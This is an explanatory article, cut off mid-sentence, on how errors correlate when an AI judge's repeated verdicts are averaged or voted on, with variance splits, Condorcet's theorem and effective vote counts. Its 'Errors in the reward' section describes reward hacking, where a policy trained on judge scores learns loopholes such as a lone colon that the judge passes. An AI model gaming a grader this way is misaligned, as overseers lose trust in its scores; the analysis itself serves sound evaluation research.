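# Correlated errors when many sampled verdicts of an AI judge are combined

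## Sampling one judge many times and combining its verdicts

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers. It receives a question and an answer, usually one written by another language model, and returns a verdict, either pass or fail or a score. Developers rely on judges because models produce far more answers than people can read, and because many tasks, such as writing a proof or giving medical advice, have no answer key that a simple program could check against. The model whose answers the judge grades is called the policy.

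The same judge can pass an answer on one call and fail it on the next. Combining verdicts from several calls reduces this random error, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias, which shifts every verdict in the same direction. When several verdicts on an answer tend to be wrong together, their errors are correlated, and extra calls help less than they would if the errors were independent.

### Why one judge returns different verdicts

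A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, converts these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called the temperature, $\gamma$, controls how random the draw is:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

A high temperature makes the token probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and the output becomes, in principle, deterministic.

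Sampling adds no information when a judge outputs a single word, because a program can read the probability of "Yes" directly from the model in one call. Sampling matters when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because an early difference in wording can change the rest of the reasoning. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained judges to work this way in *Generative Verifiers*, and such judges are still called generative verifiers. An older type of grader, the scalar reward model, maps an answer directly to a number without writing any text. It returns the same number each time, so repeated sampling cannot improve it, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*.

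One example in *Generative Verifiers* is a word problem about a man who cancels a 60-dollar cable package. He buys one streaming service for 10 dollars and a bundle of two others that normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off the bundle. The solution being graded treated 10 dollars as the full price of both bundled services, so it priced the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16 and concluded that he saves 42 dollars instead of 34. A grader without written reasoning gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier, which checked the steps one by one, gave it an average of 0.0015 across its samples. On a harder problem, a solution with an algebra error got an average of 0.438, so a good share of the samples probably missed the error.

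*Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier test-retest studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, returned the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

In a longer test, Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on an item differed from the judge's most common verdict. The rate varied widely between items. On about a third of them the verdict never changed, while on one item 56% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common one. Yagubyan had chosen pairs of answers that were similar in quality, so these results are close to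 a worst case. The order of the two answers also changed at random between trials, so some of the changes in verdict may come from the order rather than the sampling.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Even at that setting, identical inputs can produce different outputs. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines that attributes this mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size changes with demand, and the batch size very slightly affects the results of the arithmetic, occasionally enough to change a token.

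### Averaging, majority vote and self-consistency

Let $k$ be the number of verdicts on one answer. Averaging uses their mean as the answer's score. For a generative verifier, each call $i$ produces some written reasoning $v_i$ and then a probability that the next word is "Yes", and the score of answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues used $k = 32$ by default. They call this method "majority voting", although the formula takes an average and doesn't count votes. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used the same average and found that counting the "Yes" verdicts also works well. Liu and colleagues had their judge score answers from 1 to 10 and added up the $k$ scores, which ranks answers in the same order as the mean does.

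A majority vote throws away the probabilities. Write $b_i = 1$ if verdict $i$ is a pass and $b_i = 0$ if it is a fail. The combined verdict is a pass when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i > \frac{k}{2}$$

With an odd $k$ there are no ties.

Suppose a judge grades the cable solution above five times, and the five calls put the probability of "Yes" at 0.60, 0.55, 0.65, 0.05 and 0.10. (These numbers are invented.) Three calls went through the arithmetic without noticing the missing "each" and mildly favoured the solution. The other two noticed it and were strongly against. If each call returns its more likely word, the verdicts are pass, pass, pass, fail, fail, and the majority vote passes a wrong answer. The mean probability is 1.95 / 5 = 0.39, which fails the answer at a threshold of one half. Averaging gives the two objections more weight because they were more confident than the three approvals, whereas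 the vote counts all five equally. Averaging can also make the result worse, because two confident mistakes can outweigh three hesitant but correct verdicts.

Some evidence suggests that the mean is the better choice overall. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the mean of a judge's verdict distribution was more accurate than its mode, the single most likely verdict, in 92 of 120 cases. The distribution came from the verdict's token probabilities instead of $k$ samples, so the result is only indirect evidence about repeated sampling.

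Self-consistency is the oldest of these procedures, and it began with solutions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem from one model, ignored the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $m$ is the number of solutions, $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$, and the sum counts how many solutions ended in $a$. Voting this way raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same final answer even when they differ, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. A correct answer can then win with 30% of the votes if each wrong answer gets fewer. Later work used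 the policy's own majority answer as a training reward.

"Generative Verifiers" applies self-consistency to verdicts, treating the written reasoning in each call as one path among many. Wrong answers to a word problem can scatter across many values, but a pass/fail verdict has only one wrong value, so two calls that err for unrelated reasons still vote the same way. With only two possible verdicts, self-consistency is a majority vote, and the correct verdict needs more than half of the samples.

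### Choosing answers and training on the score

Developers use the combined score in two main ways. One is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers to a question, the judge scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using medical and scientific questions with between 4 and 40 answers each. The judge's picks beat a single answer by an average of 7.8 points with 4 answers to choose from and 17.2 points with 40. A stronger model graded the answers, so these gains were themselves measured by an AI judge.

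Selecting answers with repeated verdicts takes a lot of compute. Singhi and colleagues measure the compute for $S$ solutions with $V$ verdicts each as $S(1 + \lambda V)$, where $\lambda$ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. Their trained judge had $\lambda = 2$, so an answer with 32 verdicts took 65 times as much compute as the answer alone.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely in future. A widely used algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In one training step, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and a grader, here the judge, gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's mean reward $\bar{r}$, in units of the group's standard deviation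 $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. A penalty term keeps the policy close to the model it started from. For example, if four answers have average verdicts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. After many steps over many prompts, the policy produces more answers like the first and fewer like the last.

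If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Single pass/fail verdicts produce many such groups. The mean of $k$ pass/fail verdicts can take $k + 1$ values, so averaging breaks ties whether or not it makes the judge more accurate. Finer rewards seem to help somewhat. The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues replaced true/false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. Ties between answers became rarer in all eight settings, and the trained policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the scores were not consistently more accurate than the verdicts. But breaking a tie is only useful if the better answer tends to come out ahead, and some differences between averages are noise that averaging has not removed.

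*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing mathematical proofs that combines both uses. Its developers trained a judge to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and made that score the largest part of the GRPO reward for the proof-writing policy. To compare finished models, they took a majority vote over 8 verdicts per proof, and 32 in a later test. For the hardest problems, they started with 64 candidate proofs and sampled 64 verdicts on each. They kept the proofs with the highest average scores and had the policy revise them to address the judge's objections. They repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 verdicts. Human experts then marked the top-scoring proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

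### Errors in the reward

A judge gives a false positive when it passes a wrong answer and a false negative when it fails a correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders in reinforcement learning and conclude in *Checking the Checkers* that judges lean towards passing. In one study they cite, a judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on competition mathematics problems.

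GRPO computes advantages from the rewards alone. If the answer with the average verdict of 0.8 in the example above is wrong, its advantage is still +1.34, and the update makes answers like it more common. A judge that scores every answer 0.1 too high also raises the group mean by 0.1, so the error cancels and the advantages are unchanged. An error that favours a particular kind of answer does not cancel.

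A loophole is a feature of an answer that makes the judge pass it whether or not it is right. Some loopholes are crude, and Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. If the policy occasionally produces such a feature, training will reinforce it. Reward hacking occurs when the judged score rises while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. The ordinary training update is enough to cause this, without any intent on the policy's part.

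Repeated sampling reduces some of a judge's errors but not others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score essays at least three times each and found that averaging the repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate. Judges that tracked human marks about equally well still differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale in how harshly they marked the same essays, and averaging one judge's scores does not remove its harshness. When verdicts are used in training, the type of error seems to matter more than the error rate. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger can halt its progress or make its true performance collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

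## Error that varies between samples and error that repeats

Whether extra verdicts help on a given answer depends on how often a single verdict on it is right. For a fixed judge, prompt and temperature, each item (one question together with one answer to grade) has its own chance $q$ that a sampled verdict is correct. If the acceptance rate $p$ is the chance that one verdict accepts the answer, then $q = p$ when the answer is right and $q = 1 - p$ when it is wrong.

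Some of a judge's mistakes vary from call to call, but others have a stable cause and tend to repeat. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), judges checked whether AI-written reports and coding sessions met individual requirements. One requirement was that the user should see only Chinese text. The coding model wrote in English, and the judge DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because English matched the language of the user's request. A second call would probably repeat the mistake for the same reason.

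To separate the two exactly, write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and give the answer a true value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mean of $k$ verdicts then has an expected squared distance from the true value of

$$(1-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{k}$$

The term $q(1-q)/k$ is random error, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. The term $(1-q)^2$ is shared error, which doesn't depend on $k$ and so remains however many verdicts are sampled. For a single verdict, the two add up to $1-q$, the chance that the verdict is wrong. An item with $q = 0.9$ has 0.01 of shared error and 0.09 of random error, while an item with $q = 0.1$ has 0.81 of shared error and the same 0.09 of random error. Repeated verdicts differ equally often on both items, but averaging removes most of the error only on the item with $q = 0.9$.

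### Which part of the variance extra samples reduce

The same reasoning works for a whole test set. Let $\mu$ be the judge's accuracy, meaning the average of $q$ over all items. A verdict on a randomly chosen item is either correct (1) or incorrect (0), so the variance of its correctness is $\mu - \mu^2$. Subtracting and adding the average of $q^2$ splits this in two:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \left(E[q^2] - \mu^2\right) + \left(\mu - E[q^2]\right) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + E[q(1-q)]$$

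Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, uses this split to work out how much voting can gain on yes/no questions. $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ measures how much the items differ in how hard they are for this judge. $E[q(1-q)]$ measures how much verdicts on the same item differ, and it equals half the rate at which two calls on an item disagree. If the share of correct verdicts among $k$ calls takes the place of the single verdict, the variance becomes

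$$\mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{k}$$

Extra samples therefore reduce only the variation within items. The variation between items stays, and its share of the variance of a single verdict is the correlation between verdicts on the same item.

$\mathrm{Var}(q)$ doesn't measure the amount of shared error. A judge with $q = 0.1$ on every item has $\mathrm{Var}(q) = 0$, but nine in ten of its verdicts are wrong, and voting raises the error rate further.

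### What unlimited votes converge to

As the number of votes grows, the share of correct verdicts on an item settles at $q$. If $q$ is above one half, the majority is eventually correct almost every time. If $q$ is below one half, the majority is eventually wrong almost every time, and at exactly one half the vote stays a coin flip. Averaged over items, accuracy with unlimited votes is

$$V_\infty = P(q > \tfrac{1}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q = \tfrac{1}{2})$$

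Usually no item sits at exactly one half, and the limit is simply the share of items with $q$ above it.

Three votes are enough to show the effect. The majority is correct if at least two verdicts are correct, which has probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$. This differs from the accuracy of a single call by $q(1-q)(2q-1)$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Each further pair of votes moves the item's probability of a correct majority in the same direction, according to a formula that Liu (2026) derives for any odd number of votes in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*.

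Suppose a judge has $q = 0.95$ on 60% of items, $q = 0.7$ on 25% and $q = 0.1$ on 15%. (These numbers are invented.) The table gives the chance of a correct majority.

| Items | 1 vote | 3 votes | 9 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% with q = 0.95 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 25% with q = 0.7 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 15% with q = 0.1 | 10.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| All items | 76.0% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 85% |

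Accuracy rises by 9 points in total. The items at 0.7 add 7.5 points, the items at 0.95 add 3, and the items at 0.1 subtract 1.5. About nine in ten individual verdicts on the items at 0.1 are wrong, so someone who looks only at the votes sees near-unanimous support for the wrong verdict. The variance of a single verdict's correctness is 0.1824, of which 0.0879 lies between items and 0.0945 within them. With nine verdicts, the within-item part falls to 0.0105 and the between-item part stays at 0.0879.

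Peng and colleagues measured something close to this by running the judge GPT-OSS-120B nine times at temperature 1 on a sample of requirements for coding sessions. On 80.2% of the requirements, more than half of the runs were correct. On the other 19.8%, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time, three votes 6.5%, five votes 4.4% and nine votes 0%. The zero is guaranteed, because the same nine runs decided which requirements belonged to this group. Some of these requirements may have a true $q$ slightly above one half and be in the group by chance. But the formula does predict the steady fall from one vote to seven. Compared with one vote, the judge's overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine. That score gives met and unmet requirements equal weight, and only about a sixth of the coding requirements in the full benchmark were unmet, so repeated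 errors on a few unmet requirements may account for much of the drop.

A judge's accuracy can thus rise at first and fall later as votes are added, even though accuracy on each item moves in only one direction. One population in Liu's companion paper has $q = 0.8$ on 60% of items and $q = 0.3$ on the other 40%. Its accuracy is 60% with one vote, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five, then falls slowly back to 60%. Accuracy on the items at 0.8 soon approaches 100%, while accuracy on the items at 0.3, which are closer to one half, keeps falling for longer. Single-call accuracy doesn't determine whether more votes help either. A judge with $q = 1$ on 60% of items and $q = 0.375$ on the rest is right 75% of the time with one call and 60% with unlimited votes.

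### What averaging keeps and a majority vote erases

As the number of samples grows, the mean of pass/fail verdicts converges to the acceptance rate $p$, and the mean of numerical scores converges to the judge's mean score for the answer. Averaging therefore distinguishes an answer that passes 60% of the time from one that passes 90% of the time, while a majority vote over unlimited samples passes both.

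The difference matters most when the score has to rank answers. Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer at a rate of 0.4 and a wrong one at 0.2. A majority vote rejects both, and more votes won't correct its error on the correct answer. The mean for the correct answer is also below one half, but it is still higher than the mean for the wrong one. The same shared error can therefore make a pass/fail decision wrong without changing which of two answers ranks first.

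*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the mean of a judge's scores with the mode, which gives an idea of how much information a vote discards. A vote over scores with unlimited samples returns the mode, the judge's most likely score. On a scale from 1 to 9, the two answers in a pair had the same mode in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, comparing the means was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

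Shared error can also make the ranking wrong. If the judge passes a wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer's mean score settles at 0.9, and it outranks every correct answer that the judge passes less often.

### How separately drawn verdicts can be correlated

Each call to the judge samples its tokens separately, without access to the other calls, so the verdicts on a given item are independent. Their errors can still be correlated when calls are compared across many items.

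Take one of the items at 0.1 from the example above. If the first verdict on it is wrong, the second still has a 90% chance of being wrong, exactly as it would if the first had been right. Now pick an item at random without knowing its $q$. The first verdict is wrong with probability 24%. If it is wrong, there is a 56% chance that the item is one of those at 0.1, although they make up only 15% of the set. The chance that the second verdict is wrong too is

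$$\frac{E[(1-q)^2]}{1-\mu} = \frac{0.1455}{0.24} \approx 61\%$$

The first error makes a second more likely without causing it. It is evidence about which item was drawn, and the item influences both verdicts. Similarly, when a coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases lands tails, a second tails with that coin becomes more likely, even though the tosses don't affect each other.

Two assumptions are enough to justify this picture. The first is that the order of the calls carries no information, so that "right, wrong, right" is as likely as "wrong, right, right". The second is that the sequence of calls could in principle go on forever. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then guarantees that the verdicts behave as if each item had a fixed $q$ and every call were an independent draw from it.

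The assumption fails if calls share more than the item. Liu demonstrated this with a cache that returned each generated answer to a math problem three times before fetching a new one. The first two calls therefore always agreed, and a forecast of accuracy with more votes, based on those two calls, was off by up to 0.78 points. A judge that can read its own earlier verdicts would also break the assumption, because some of its votes would be partly copies of earlier ones.

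### Low accuracy, inconsistency and poor calibration

Shared error is easy to confuse with other faults of a judge, and a judge can have any of them without the others.

A judge can have low accuracy without having any shared error that survives a vote. A judge with $q = 0.6$ on every item is right 60% of the time, but enough votes bring its accuracy close to 100%. A judge that is always right on 90% of items and always wrong on the rest stays at 90% however often it votes. Liu observed a smaller reversal of this kind on QNLI, a set of questions about whether a sentence answers a question. The small model Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 0.2 with one call, and 1.04 points more accurate with five votes.

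Consistency is a poor measure of shared error, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders so that position should not affect the overall split of verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, where 1 means that a judge never changed its verdicts between runs. Part of that score is due to the study's use of temperature 0, which raises reliability for every judge. Qwen 3 8B also had the strongest position bias, and the share of its verdicts that favoured a given position was 19.2 points away from an even split.

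A judge can become less consistent without its scores sharing more error. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between the mean scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88. The responses were fairly easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels, but almost all of the extra scatter was the kind that averaging removes.

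A judge is well calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 80% of the answers with a mean score of 0.8 are right. Such a judge can still make shared errors. Suppose 100 answers look alike to the judge, 80 of them are right, and each gets a mean score of 0.8. The calibration is perfect, but a majority vote passes all 100, including the 20 wrong ones, which each have $q = 0.2$. If a judge instead passes every right answer 55% of the time and every wrong answer 45% of the time, its scores are badly calibrated, because an answer with a mean score of 0.55 is certain to be right, but a majority vote over enough samples makes almost no mistakes.

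### Changing the temperature

Shared error is partly a product of the setup. If the judge repeats a mistake, the developer can raise the temperature, reword the prompt or swap the order of the answers, which should make the mistake appear on some calls and not on others. But each of these changes gives every item a new $q$. The new judge may be better or worse than the old one, and the vote on each item still converges to the verdict determined by whether the new $q$ is above or below one half.

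For a judge that outputs only a single word, the sampling formula implies that doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds between "Yes" and "No". An item with $q = 0.1$ has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 3, so $q$ rises to 0.25. The judge now gets it right more often, but the majority is still wrong. No temperature can move such an item across one half, because the square root of odds below 1 is also below 1. In the three-group example, doubling the temperature lowers single-call accuracy from 76.0% to 67.7%. Three votes then add 5.6 points instead of 3.6, but the resulting accuracy of 73.2% is still lower than that of one call at the original temperature. With unlimited votes, accuracy is 85%, as before.

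Liu's measurements with short yes/no answers follow this pattern for one judge. The task was to say whether two Quora questions were duplicates. When the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, Llama 3.1-8B's single-call accuracy fell from about 65% to 60%, and the gain from five votes went from -0.06 to +2.57 points. The verdicts had become less correlated, so voting helped more, but five votes at the high temperature were still less accurate than one call at the low one. For Phi-4-mini on the same task, temperature made little difference to accuracy.

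Temperature has a less predictable effect on a judge that reasons before its verdict, because it changes which lines of reasoning the judge follows and can move $q$ across one half in either direction. At temperature 0, the judge follows a single line of reasoning built from the most likely next tokens. That line may not end in the verdict that most lines of reasoning reach, so its verdict may differ from the result of an unlimited vote. In *Rating Roulette*, three judges checked summaries for factual consistency. Without sampling, each scored between 1.4 and 3.0 points below the majority vote of its own three sampled runs.

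The best case for a higher temperature comes from *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026). The judge, GPT-5.4, scored four answers, one of them correct, in whole numbers from 1 to 10. Single-call accuracy was about the same at temperatures 0 and 1, but the average of eight calls picked the correct answer 81.5% of the time at temperature 1 and 77.1% at temperature 0. When 7 and 8 are both likely scores for an answer, repeated calls at temperature 1 return both, and their average reflects how likely each one is. Some of this gain comes from breaking ties, because Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as an error, and averaging eight scores at temperature 1 cut ties from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%.

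Some inconsistencies barely change with temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often judges contradicted themselves about the same pair of answers. For the small model Qwen3-4B on hard pairs, the score was 0.379 at both temperature 0.1 and temperature 0.9. Contradictions caused by sampling should become more common as temperature rises, so these probably come from something in the input.

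### Rewording the prompt and swapping the answers

If each call draws one of several prompts at random, the new $q$ of an item is the average of its values under the individual prompts, weighted by how often each prompt comes up:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = \sum_j w_j q_j$$

Suppose an item has $q = 0.1$ under one wording and 0.9 and 0.8 under two others. Using all three equally often gives an average of 0.6, so the vote, which was reliably wrong under the first wording, now tends to be right. The objection holds in this case because the error came from the wording, and varying the wording turned it into random error. Varying the wording can also make results worse. If the values are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.43, and a developer would have done better using only the best wording.

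Changing a prompt's wording fairly often moves the probability of a verdict across one half, at least among close calls. Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, asking each judge 20 times per wording, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Prompts that set a different standard can have larger effects, and the direction is hard to predict. In Peng and colleagues' coding tasks, telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

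Liu's test of random rewording shows that the gain from voting can mislead when considered alone. Phi-4-mini answered QNLI questions at temperature 2, with one of eight wordings drawn at random for each call. Combining three votes raised accuracy from 76.50% to 81.15%, but a single call with the plain wording was right on 84.28% of the same questions. The rewording had created much of the random error that voting then removed.

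Results elsewhere are slightly more favourable, but the gains are small. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on 30 decisions about legal documents. A vote over three identical calls changed accuracy by between -0.40 and +0.41 points, while a vote over three different prompts raised it by 0.19 to 1.11 points relative to single calls with those prompts. The varied vote cost more than twice as much for one of the models, and a further sample of 93 decisions didn't establish a benefit.

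Swapping the order of two answers is the most targeted of these changes because it addresses a known bias. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. If the better answer always comes second, a majority vote is reliably wrong. With a random order on each call, $q$ becomes 0.6, and the vote slowly becomes more accurate as calls are added. If the judge always picks whichever answer comes first, random order gives $q = 0.5$, and the vote is right half the time however many calls are made. This is fairer than a fixed order but doesn't show which answer is better.

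Swapping the order of the two answers can only help where the order affects the verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of the pairs in MT-Bench and 17% of those in JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. On the remaining pairs, the verdict was the same in both orders, whether right or wrong. A judge that misses an algebra error because it can't follow the derivation will miss it in either position.

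## How correlated repeated verdicts are and what they are worth

The classic argument for taking more votes is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a jury that decides by majority, and it has three premises:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Every juror has the same chance of being right, and this chance is above one half.
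- The votes are independent, so learning that one juror is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong.

If all three hold, the majority becomes more accurate with every two jurors added, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

Repeated pass/fail verdicts from one judge can meet the theorem's first two premises. The invented judge from the previous section has $q = 0.95$ on 60% of items, 0.7 on 25% and 0.1 on 15%. Each call is right 76% of the time across all items, so the theorem gives an accuracy of 85.5% with three votes, 95.8% with nine and 100% in the limit. The true figures are 79.6%, 82.5% and 85%. They are lower because the calls are not independent: a call is wrong 24% of the time overall, but 61% of the time when another call on the same item was wrong.

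The calls are independent if we consider one item at a time, but then the second premise fails on 15% of the items, where each call is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the same dilemma for human juries. Jurors who never speak to each other still make correlated mistakes if they all heard the same lying witness. If we consider only trials with a convincing liar, their votes may be independent, but each juror is probably wrong.

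The encyclopedia entry also gives a weaker premise under which adding votes still never lowers accuracy. It requires $q$ to lie any given distance above one half at least as often as it lies the same distance below. Accuracy then usually levels off below 100%, at the unlimited-vote limit from the previous section. The invented judge's accuracy rises even though 15% of its items have $q = 0.1$ and none have $q = 0.9$, which breaks this condition. Without the condition, however, a rise is not guaranteed. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, in one model of positively correlated votes, enlarging a jury can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it only after that.

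### The effective number of votes

Let $B_i$ be 1 if verdict $i$ on a randomly chosen item is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each $B_i$ has variance $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the judge's accuracy, and any two of them have covariance $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts. The variance of a sum of $k$ verdicts contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, so the variance of their mean is

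$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} B_i\right) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The mean of $n$ independent verdicts would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of votes equals the actual number, $k$, if $\rho = 0$, and falls to one if $\rho = 1$, however large $k$ is. For values of $\rho$ in between, it rises with $k$ but never exceeds $1/\rho$.

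In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applies the formula to votes from different models and credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys in 1965. A pollster learns less from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to resemble each other. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached a similar result for numerical estimates with correlated errors. They found that the upper limit on the value of such sources tends to be "remarkably low".

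For the invented judge, the variance split in the previous section gives $\rho = 0.0879 / 0.1824 \approx 0.48$. The table shows what votes are worth at this and other correlations.

| ρ | 3 votes | 9 votes | 32 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.80 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.66 | 4 |
| 0.48 | 1.53 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
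| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

At $\rho = 0.48$, 32 votes are worth about two, and nine votes already get most of the way there.

The formula is useful for planning a test of the judge itself. With $\rho = 0.48$, nine verdicts on each of 1,000 items give about as precise an estimate of the judge's accuracy as single verdicts on 1,850 separate items. If more labelled items are available, using the same 9,000 calls on 9,000 different items gives a much more precise estimate.

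The effective number applies to an item drawn at random, not to a particular answer. For a particular answer, all 32 calls count in full towards estimating how often the judge accepts it, although even a perfect estimate may lead to the wrong verdict.

Putting the effective number of votes into Condorcet's theorem also doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. Liu shows that two votes, with ties broken by a coin flip, are exactly as accurate as one, which is 76% for the invented judge. Thirty-two of its votes have an effective number of two, but their majority is about 85% accurate. The formula for the effective number compares variances, while the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how many items the judge gets right more than half the time and how many less than half.

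### Measured correlations for single judges

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly the errors of real judges are correlated. They repeatedly sampled judges from two model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and MiniMax's M2 series, at temperature 0.7. On one of their test sets, LLMBar, which is designed to mislead judges, each judge had to pick the better answer in each of 419 pairs.

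On LLMBar, $\rho$ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. By the formula above, unlimited votes from one judge would be worth at most 1.06 independent votes for Qwen3 and about 1.4 to 1.5 for MiniMax.

The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Because the judge is right less than half the time, adding independent votes should have lowered its accuracy, to about 0.445 with three and 0.431 with five. The correlation between votes explains why there was no large fall, but not why there was a small rise. The rise from one vote to five is about eight items out of 419, so it may be chance. Part of it may also come from temperature, because the one-vote figure equals the judge's accuracy in a separate run at temperature 0.1.

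To predict the accuracy of a vote, Yang and colleagues used the beta-binomial model. It assumes that $q$ varies across items according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the mean of this distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and the correlation between two verdicts is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The judge's accuracy and correlation therefore determine both parameters:

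$$\alpha = \frac{\mu(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-\mu)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is small, most items have a $q$ close to $\mu$. When $\rho$ is large, they pile up near 0 and 1, so the judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on others. The probability that exactly $j$ of $k$ verdicts are correct is

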